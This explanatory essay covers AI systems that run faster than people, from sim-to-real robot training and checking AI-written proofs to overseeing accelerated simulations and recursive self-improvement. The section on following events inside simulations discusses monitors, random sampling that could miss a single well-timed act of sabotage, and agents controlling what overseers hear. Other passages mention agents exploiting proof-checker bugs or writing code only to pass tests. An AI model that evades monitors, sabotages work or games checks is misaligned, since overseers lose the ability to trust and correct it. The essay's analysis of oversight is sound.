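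In simulation, the trained robot climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time. The real ANYmal also went up and down stairs, but less reliably, and Rudin and colleagues limited its speed to 0.6 metres a second. They attribute the difference mainly to the map of the ground, which the robot builds from laser measurements. Training had included random errors of up to 10 centimetres in the map's heights, but this evidently wasn't enough. One possible reason is that nearby points in a real map are often wrong together. Independent errors at 108 points tend to cancel out, but if a whole stair edge appears in the wrong place, the robot will misjudge the step.

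Training on the real robot avoids mismatches between the simulation and the real world. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk in the real world, using a method designed to need relatively few trials. They warn that long trial and error can damage a legged robot. Engineers can combine the two approaches by training a network in simulation, where it goes through its first thousands of falls, and then fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller amount of real data to correct errors caused by the simulation.

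### A humanoid that could kick only in simulation

Walking on two legs leaves less room for error. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, Spraggett (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot, 50 centimetres tall, to play football. With about 4,000 copies simulated on a single computer, the robot learned to kick in 49 minutes, walk in 74 and jump in 44.

The kick reached its target in nine out of ten attempts, compared with four for the team's previous method, and was over four times as fast. But the robot fell in two of the ten attempts, and never with the older method. Spraggett had randomly varied the simulation, but the skills still did not work on the real robot.

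Fast training was still useful because failed experiments took little time. Spraggett ran 33 experiments to find suitable rewards for the kick, which would take about 27 hours at 49 minutes each, but over five months at five days each. However, Spraggett could not find out how the real robot differed from the simulator by repeating the training in that same simulator. Some of the kicking and walking movements looked unnatural, and Spraggett considered them hard to transfer to the real robot. The jumps, which the robot had learned by imitating recordings of people, looked more natural.

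One student's project on a small custom robot is weak evidence about what is possible now. Genesis AI wrote in May 2026 that training in simulation had produced strong results in controlling humanoid robots. But the company also found that simulated training data still needed a lot of work to match the conditions in which robots would operate. It trained the models in its own trials only on real data.

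### From trained agents to human-level AI

Part of Spigler's analogy holds. An agent can practise in a simulation that runs at its own speed, where mistakes hurt nobody, and what it learns can work in the real world if the simulation is accurate enough. The work on ANYmal resembles the cycle Spigler described, since researchers used measurements from the real robot in the simulation, trained a network there, and then tested it in the real world.

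The largest runs are poor evidence of how fast one mind can run, though, because each ANYmal and each game of Dota ran more slowly than real time. An Atari agent whose game ran at 11 times real time is a better example of one agent running faster than real time, but a very simple one. A researcher in Spigler's society would have to remember what happened last week, follow a long argument and talk to colleagues. Ten thousand separate weeks of experience would not give one researcher the equivalent of two centuries of continuous experience.

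Decisions also become much more expensive when a language model makes them. The walking robots made about 147 million decisions in 20 minutes. If a language model wrote 500 tokens before each one, it would write 74 billion tokens, more than half of what OpenAI's agents wrote while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. At $40 per million tokens, this would cost about $3 million. Collecting examples outside a simulation can take far longer. One update of the walking network used 98,304 examples, and a laboratory running ten four-day tests at a time would need over a century to produce that many.

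A human-level agent should need far less practice, because it can reason about its failures and use what it has learned elsewhere. People, for example, don't have to fall thousands of times to learn that ice is slippery. This helps Spigler's proposal but weakens the analogy behind it, because agents that learn mainly by reasoning don't resemble the ones Spigler used as evidence.

This kind of training is also hard to apply to discovery, because the program has to detect success before it can reward it. Everyone can agree on whether a robot has crossed a room, and the robot can reuse that skill thousands of times, whereas a new scientific theory is needed only once and often nobody can score an unfinished one. Even in games, people supplied a good deal of guidance. Berner and colleagues used their own knowledge of Dota to reward OpenAI Five for collecting resources as well as for winning,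 and report that these extra rewards were important.

AlphaStar gives the clearest evidence of how much such guidance can matter. It began by imitating recorded human games. When Vinyals and colleagues left those games out of a simplified version of the experiment, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's very easy built-in opponent. An agent may have to make thousands of choices, each from up to 10²⁶ possible actions, before it learns whether it has won. DeepMind concluded that the system had almost no chance of developing successful strategies in such a game without some prior knowledge.

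People disagree about how inventive AlphaStar became after that start. The Register reported that it struggled to come up with new strategies, while one professional said it had shown strategies he hadn't thought of. Both may be right, since an agent can find new variations on human play without finding an entirely new way to win. Either way, imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of human players, and the practice that followed put it above 99.8%.

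Fast simulation is most promising for discovery when people already know all the rules and a program can recognise a correct answer. Theorem proving with a proof checker meets both conditions, so an agent can search for a new theorem without waiting for the outside world. If no attempt succeeds, however, the agent gets no useful reward, and someone has to supply easier problems or partial results first.

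Simulations can also help researchers study the physical world when they have good measurements to start from. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to move simulated animal bodies the way recorded animals moved. The simulated rat learned from five-second clips, and when it later tried to follow much longer recordings, about 83% of its attempts were still on track after two minutes. Biologists can use such a model to estimate the forces in a rat's joints, which are extremely hard to measure while the animal runs around. But many combinations of forces can produce the same movement, so faster simulated practice alone isn't enough to determine which one the rat used.

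## Checking the work of a system that runs faster than people

An agent that writes 750 tokens a second produces about 34,000 words a minute. At a reading speed of 250 words a minute, about 135 people would have to read at once to keep up with it. If the agent never stops and each reader works 40 hours a week, that takes nearly 570 people. Even an agent on a standard service, at 54 tokens a second, would need about ten readers at a time.

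Someone or something has to check the final answer, though nobody has to read all the reasoning if there is another way to check it. Safety is only one reason. Engineers can't rely on a calculation that may contain a mistake, and mathematicians who build on a false theorem waste their work. Checking is therefore part of the task, and if it stays at human speed, it limits how much faster the whole task can get, by Amdahl's law.

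### More answers than anyone can check

Suppose a system produces g answers a week, people can check c of them, and a share q of the answers they check is right. Then:

confirmed answers per week = q × the smaller of g and c

Suppose an AI system proposes 20 hypotheses a week, a laboratory can test five, and one in five is right. The laboratory confirms one a week. If the system becomes ten times as fast and proposes 200, the laboratory still confirms one a week, but the backlog of untested hypotheses grows by 195 a week instead of 15. The system could instead use its speed to think ten times as long about each of 20 hypotheses. If two in five of those it sends to the laboratory are then right, the laboratory confirms two a week.

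Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*) that 44% had seen their main bottleneck move to later stages of research, such as experiments. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

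The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. It also recorded their impressions rather than counting hypotheses. A larger backlog can even be useful, because a laboratory with more ideas to choose from can test the best ones first if it can identify them. Still, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI research agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

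### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Expert referees can take months to check one difficult paper.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs needed repairs within the first few days, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The withdrawal rate of 0.4% includes only errors found within a day.

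One mistake can do more damage when results build on each other. If each step in a chain of ten results has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance. A fast system can finish such a chain before anyone has checked the first result. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time.

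About 45% of the manuscripts came with some code for Lean, a widely used proof checker, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the program. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with any Lean code.

### What a proof checker certifies

A mathematician or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks them. This can work even for very long proofs. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model has formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a well-known list of 100 challenges for proof checkers.

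The kernel verifies that the formal proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement is the one the paper claims to prove. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is an intermediate result.

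Other mismatches are harder to spot. If a formal theorem begins "for every whole number that is both even and odd", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such number exists. A long definition may hide an impossible condition like this. Xena therefore recommends a series of tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and wrote in November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release.

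People still have to read the formal statements, but this is much less work than reading the proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten other results with Lean code for each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a person can check the translation by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the price of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Paying an expert $100 an hour to read the papers at one page an hour would cost $24,900, about twelve times as much as finding the proofs.

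The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding them, causing a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being told to. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several independent checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

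With this much protection, the riskiest part is probably the choice of statements and definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to translate mathematics into formal language but object to doing it as quickly as possible. They expect a bad job to do lasting damage. For instance, a poorly chosen definition would affect every theorem that uses it.

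### Tests and reviewing models

Few answers outside mathematics come with a formal proof. Codreanu told Hall that researchers have to test a predicted protein function in a living system. Automated laboratories don't yet remove the delay from such tests. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

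For software, automated tests can run in seconds, but they certify only that the program gave the right results in those tests. If a program passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, a standard rule gives 95% confidence that it fails less often than:

highest likely failure rate = 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 successful tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, so a program that customers use a million times a day could still fail a thousand times a day. This limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the agent hasn't written the program just to pass them.

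Some faults take a long time to appear, however fast the computer is. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of faster computing, Sandberg notes that the testing time needed to find bugs is proportional to the average time between failures. Running a program faster exposes its internal bugs sooner, and adding testers also helps. But if a fault depends on what users or the environment do, testers may have to wait for it in real time.

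A second AI model can review work as fast as the first one produces it. Suppose a batch contains 100 wrong answers and a reviewing model catches 80% of them, leaving 20. If a second reviewer also catches 80% of errors, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, four remain. If it misses the same errors, all 20 remain. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so a different model is better for the second review.

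Models that review work are most reliable when they find a fault that people can confirm. Anyone can run an example that triggers a bug in a proof checker, so it doesn't matter whether the model that found it is trustworthy. A model's report that a proof contains no errors is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

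### Following events inside the simulation

Checking results does not show what the agents did to get them. Spigler expected the known difficulties of containing a powerful AI to get worse in an accelerated simulation, because people would struggle to follow events even at moderate speed-ups. Useful results could also arrive faster than society can adapt to them, which Spigler compares to a full stockpile of thermonuclear weapons appearing in the Middle Ages.

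Hutter suggested that outside observers could record an accelerated society and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind as it ran. If the society runs 100 times faster than real time, replaying one day at normal speed takes 100 days. Observers could keep up by watching a random 1% of the recording. They would then have a 99% chance of seeing at least one instance of something that happens 500 separate times, but only a 1% chance of seeing something brief that happens once. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find bad habits, but it would probably miss a single well-timed act of sabotage.

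Hutter expected even the recording equipment to fall behind eventually, so that outsiders could measure only rough statistics. The fast society might choose to slow down and give people information at the highest rate they can absorb. That would help with communication, but it has a weakness as a safety measure because the agents would decide what people hear.

An automatic monitor can check all of the output and send only suspicious passages to people. If it selects one word in a thousand from an agent writing 34,000 words a minute, a single reader can cover seven agents. Whether this is safe depends on what the monitor misses. Sandberg discusses a similar problem with circuit-breakers, rules that automatically halt trading on a stock exchange. They stop the kinds of event someone described in advance but may let others through, and so create a false sense of security. A rule that is too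 sensitive produces false alarms, which for an AI monitor would use up the readers' time.

### Institutions that cannot keep pace

Sandberg's broader concern is that people and institutions still decide slowly while the systems they oversee speed up. Someone who reacts too late when steering a boat tends to oversteer, because each correction responds to an old position. Likewise, an empire can't hold a province that rebels and digs in before the army arrives. The empire can give local governors the power to respond, and operators could similarly let a fast monitor stop an agent without waiting for a manager. But Sandberg warns that automating more of government may produce opaque decisions with little legitimacy.

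People can have very little time to deliberate. By Sandberg's figures, a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a call, but only five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. People can prepare for such cases by agreeing on responses beforehand, but this works only for situations that someone foresaw, and a fast research system is useful partly because it produces unexpected results.

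Competition makes the gap harder to close. Sandberg cites a model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which safety work slows the teams down and they tend to end up with an unsafe system. In the model, the risk increases when teams know how far the others have got. Engineers also have a reason to let fast systems deal mainly with each other and leave people out of everyday work, because the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation.

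### Pausing or running more slowly

The operator can also make the system wait while people review its work. For a job that consists of 100 hours of thinking at standard speed, a model that runs 14 times as fast gives these results:

| Pauses for review | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 hours | 14 |
| 4 of half an hour | 9.1 hours | 11 |
| 10 of one hour | 17.1 hours | 5.8 |
| 40 of one hour | 47.1 hours | 2.1 |

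A few short reviews add little time if the reviewers are ready when the agent stops. Slowing the model down so that one person can read everything adds far more. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 5.6 tokens a second, about a tenth of the standard speed, so the same job would take 40 days.

The best time to pause is just before an action that people can't undo. Sandberg stresses that an early irreversible choice, such as publishing information, removes the chance to choose later with better knowledge. Operators can undo most actions inside a simulated world if they have saved an earlier state, so the agents can often continue at full speed there. Review matters more when a design, program or instruction leaves the simulation. Spigler's cycle of simulated work and outside experiments already has a natural stopping point there.

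Whether a particular pause is worthwhile depends on the harm it is likely to prevent:

expected benefit = chance that the action is harmful × chance that the review catches it × cost of the harm

If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a review catches 80% of those, and each harmful action would cost $50,000, a review is worth $400 on average. Pausing for an hour to review an action makes sense if the delay and the reviewer's time together cost less than that. If the action is a repair to software that criminals are already attacking, the delay may cost much more, and it may be better to install the repair first and review it afterwards.

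Sandberg makes a similar point about society as a whole. Slowing down gives people more time to prepare for a dangerous change, but it also exposes them for longer to existing dangers, such as nuclear war. The extra time helps most with problems that people solve by learning from experience, and less with those that require foresight or insight.

A company that pauses alone may fall behind competitors that don't. Governments can avoid this by setting the same limit for everyone, and Sandberg mentions mandatory delays on stock markets as an example. Such a delay limits how fast a trading program can act, but not how fast it computes. A similar rule for AI agents could limit how many payments or messages they send per hour, which would be easier to check from outside than how fast they compute.

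## Whether a faster system could keep making itself faster

Agents that think faster can design better computers sooner, and better computers would make them think even faster. Spigler's "Temporal Singularity" is the start of such a loop. According to an older argument, the loop would reach unlimited speed within four years.

### Doublings that add up to four years

For decades, computers roughly doubled in speed every two years. The engineers who designed them were human, so they thought no faster with each new machine. Suppose that equally capable AI agents take over and run on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then move to the new computers, where two years' work takes one year, and after the next doubling it takes six months. The total is:

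2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches four years but never passes it. Agents that started at half the speed of human engineers would need four years for the first doubling and eight for all of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, put the argument in this form in 1996. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls the result a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. If each doubling of speed also made the agents 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both grow without limit in the same four years.

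Chalmers credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was mainly concerned with the number of artificial researchers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

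growth of c per year = R × x
proportional growth of x per year = 0.1733 × c

With the constant set at 0.1733, computing power per dollar doubles every four years when people do all the research. Machines enlarge the research community, a larger community lowers the price of computing faster, and cheaper computing buys more machines. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes more than 21. Running more copies can therefore also drive this feedback loop, if the copies can divide the research between them.

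Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because such results usually mean that the equations are no longer valid. The weak point here was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling, since past declines had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

The four-year series needs five assumptions:

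1. The agents can do all the research that a doubling requires.
2. Nothing except their thinking takes time.
3. Every doubling takes the same amount of thinking.
4. A computer twice as powerful makes the agents think twice as fast.
5. No physical limit stops the process.

The 1996 article predicted a singularity by 2021, but Yudkowsky soon stopped taking the doubling series literally. In a mailing-list message titled *Re*, Yudkowsky (1998) calls it an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible scenario, because nothing justifies assuming endless equal doublings. He also calls the series pessimistic because it leaves out new technologies and any rise in intelligence.

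The economist Robin Hanson had objected earlier, in another message titled *Re* (Hanson, 1996), that computer power is not the same as smartness. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in rating, according to a post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. This is a good argument against expecting intelligence to explode along with speed. It is a weaker argument against the speed explosion itself, because agents that design the next chip in half the time keep the series going even if they are no cleverer than before.

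A weak form of the loop already exists, since chip engineers use computers to design faster ones. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an online essay, asks what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or had computers from 2018. It argues that the old machines would not return progress to its 1998 level. The engineers would still have the same brains, whereas AI engineers on slower computers would think more slowly.

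### The Temporal Singularity

Spigler defines the Temporal Singularity as the moment when someone starts a "minimal simulation", the smallest one that can set off runaway self-improvement. The term refers to the start of this process, not to infinite speed at the end. The process requires runaway growth only in the simulation's speed, not in the agents' intelligence.

Spigler argues that even a small advantage over ordinary research could be enough to start repeated speedups, because progress compounds. The agents may not need general intelligence if a narrow system is better than people at improving computers. But a narrow system that designs circuits and leaves testing and manufacturing to people does not meet the first assumption of the series, so the human work would soon limit its progress.

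If a system did keep making itself faster, a simulated civilisation could live through thousands or millions of years while little time passed outside. Spigler suggests that this might help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that other civilisations seem likely to exist in our galaxy but we have seen no sign of them. Travel between stars would seem unbearably slow to a civilisation living that fast, so it might stay at home. It would also need a great deal of power, and astronomers might be able to detect the structures it built around its star to collect that power. These ideas are speculative and add no evidence that the process would work.

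### The view from inside and outside

Hutter describes how a speed explosion would look to insiders, who live in the accelerated society, and to outsiders, who watch it. In the four-year series, every doubling takes the insiders two years of their own time. After ten doublings they have lived through 20 years, while just under four years have passed outside. Their next two years take 17 outside hours. If the series never ended, the insiders would have an endless future within a finite outside time, and the outside world would appear to them to slow to a halt.

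Hutter compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches its centre in a finite time, but a distant observer never sees the astronaut finish crossing the edge. Here, people outside see the whole process end within a few years, while those inside never reach its end.

Outsiders would first notice factories, because machines in the physical world have to build the computers that insiders design. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward explosion, in which computers take up more and more matter. Outsiders could safely watch an inward explosion, but they would lose the competition for resources in an outward one. Today's growth combines the two, since the industry builds both better computers and more of them.

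Outsiders might not recognise any intelligence in what they saw, because an efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Insiders would not feel any cleverer if their minds and surroundings sped up together. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion could happen without anyone experiencing an intelligence explosion.

The second assumption is wrong because the insiders still have to wait for factories to make new chips. If that takes six months, insiders who think 1,024 times as fast as people wait 512 years by their own clock.

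### Adding a factory to the series

Suppose, with an invented figure, that each doubling needs six months outside the simulation to design, make and install the chips, on top of the agents' research. The time for n doublings becomes:

time in years = 4 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2ⁿ) + n ÷ 2

The first part still approaches four, but the second grows by half a year with every doubling:

| Doubling | Thinking | Outside work | Time since the start | Time without outside work |
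|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 6 months | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 6 months | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 6 months | 6.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 6 months | 9 years | 4 years |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 6 months | 14 years | 4 years |

The total no longer converges. Progress settles at one doubling every six months, which is fast but finite. Amdahl's law applies again, because the outside work doesn't speed up. If that work took two years, the doublings would never come faster than one every two years, however fast the agents ran.

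The two years that each doubling historically took already included time in factories. If 18 months went to thinking and six to outside work, faster thinking could make doublings at most four times as frequent. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect chip manufacturing to dampen self-improvement, because nobody can speed up physical work without limit. New designs also need physical tests, some of which depend on fixed quantities such as the rate of a chemical reaction.

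### Harder research and physical limits

The third assumption was that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each takes r times as much as the one before, and there is no outside work, the total is:

time for all doublings = 4 ÷ (2 − r) years, if r is less than 2

At r = 1.5, the total rises from four years to eight. At r = 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling still takes two years. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

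Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. That is an increase of about 14% per doubling over 22 doublings. With r = 1.14, the series still adds up to less than five years, so if difficulty kept rising at the historical rate, it would barely delay the explosion.

The fourth assumption is more doubtful, because Moore's law does not measure how fast one mind can think. Erdil calculated a 45% gain in serial speed over two generations of Nvidia chips, and at that rate serial speed takes nearly four generations to double. The rest of the added computing power mostly helps to run more copies. More copies can keep Solomonoff's version of the loop going, but not a series that depends on faster thinking.

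Physical limits are further away. Sandberg cites a theoretical maximum of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, though its contents would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. In ordinary matter, a molecular computer that switches more than 10¹⁵ times a second starts to break its own chemical bonds. Sandberg puts today's switching speeds below the hard limits by a factor of about 100,000, or about 17 doublings. The original series would complete these doublings in four years, and the version with six months of outside work would take about 12 and a half.

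The speed of light would slow a large model before that. At 10¹⁵ steps a second, a signal covers at most 300 nanometres per step. A ball of diamond with that radius would hold about 20 billion bits at one bit per atom, the greatest density Sandberg thinks likely. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight needs over a trillion bits, so signals would take several steps to cross it even at that density.

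Computing may have more room to get cheaper. Sandberg modeled the history of computing power per dollar with curves that eventually level off. The median curve allows another 20 orders of magnitude of improvement, and 95% of the curves allow at least five. Cheaper computing, too, would increase the number of agents more than the speed of each one.

### Why the loop might work anyway

If agents find a way to run their own model twice as fast on the same chips, an operator can install the new software within hours, without waiting for a new factory. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level by a factor of three a year. Sandberg gives a lower figure for algorithms in general, with gains often 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

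A software-based loop still has delays. AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which Genewein and colleagues expect to grow larger as research advances. Each chip also limits how fast any program can run a given model on it. A software loop might therefore speed up sharply at first, then run out of improvements until the next chips arrive.

The agents could also shorten the outside delay, such as by designing better factory equipment. If each doubling cut the delay by 20%, the waits would add up to two and a half years, and the whole series would again converge, after six and a half years. But every delay has a minimum. If this one could not fall below a week, progress would settle at one doubling a week. At that pace, the 17 doublings before Sandberg's limit would take about four months, so a loop with a fixed delay can still be very fast if the delay is short.

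The loop could matter even if it eventually stopped. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which requires an average acceleration of a little over ten times. In the version with a factory, the agents are already 16 times as fast after their fourth doubling, less than six years from the start. Experiments would still slow many fields, and according to the essay, the largest gains would likely be in mathematics, computer science and computational biology.

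### What AI has already sped up

The evidence is weakest for chips. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-assisted hardware design and AlphaEvolve, a system that has improved circuits for chips in production. These examples show that AI can help improve chips, but not how much sooner the chips arrive. According to Harris, OpenAI's models also helped improve the software behind GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast service, but it isn't clear how much of the speedup came from that.

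Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a direct test of how much Claude can speed up training software. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

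A 52-fold gain on a small test program does not mean that AI can make a company's main training run 52 times as fast, because engineers have usually removed the obvious inefficiencies from that run already. The result still matters for the self-improvement loop because speeding up existing software is one of the easier kinds of research to automate. An agent can check its work just by timing the new program and comparing its output with the original's.

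Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the best model let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

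Claude has also run a research project from start to finish, on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor supervision and training on correct answers in about a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time in total and $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

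More code and faster experiments do not necessarily mean faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to measure the overall effect on progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but calls this very uncertain.

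Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically.

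The same pattern appears in METR's wider tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Agents that improve software quickly but choose poor research questions would still need people for part of each cycle.

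### How far people expect it to go

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's results suggest that the first stage is much stronger than Davidson had thought. In the second, computing power for experiments could still become the limit, although it has not prevented the pace from doubling so far. The third looks slightly stronger than before. Davidson thinks full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without continued acceleration, and that whether progress would keep accelerating "could go either way".

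Other estimates vary widely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding as well.

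*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year and human research effort about 4%. Once AI effort matches human effort, total effort would grow far faster than it does today. The 25-fold figure combines a 2.5-fold annual increase in computing power for running models with a tenfold annual increase in efficiency. Both increases determine how many AI researchers a company can run, so they support Solomonoff's idea of a growing population better than they support a series of ever-faster minds.

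Genewein and colleagues consider four routes from human-level AI to systems that outperform large organisations: larger models with more computing power, new kinds of AI, groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. On the fourth route, systems can improve their own code and chips, produce knowledge that later systems learn from, or divide work efficiently enough to free up resources for more agents. Growth could in principle become faster than exponential, but they expect obstacles in any finite system to make it level off, following an S-shaped curve.

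Several proposed obstacles to self-improvement apply mainly to making a system more intelligent. Models may run out of good training data, today's neural networks may be the wrong design, or systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form new ones. None of these would stop agents from making the same model run faster. It is also hard to test whether a system has become more intelligent than people, but easy to test whether it has become faster.

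The other obstacles also affect speed. Research gets harder, governments or companies may deliberately slow development, and the supply of money, energy and chips may not keep up. Anthropic also names chip production and electricity as possible limits, though it considers a stall unlikely.

One doubling in the pace of progress, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, cannot show whether the loop will run away. If each doubling includes six months of outside work, the first four take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, so the process seems to be accelerating towards a limit, as the original series does. The intervals level off at six months, but this becomes clear only later. Genewein and colleagues want researchers to look for laws that would predict such a plateau from early data. Without them, an observer would have to wait four or five doublings to tell the two cases apart, and by then the agents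 would be 16 to 32 times as fast as at the start.
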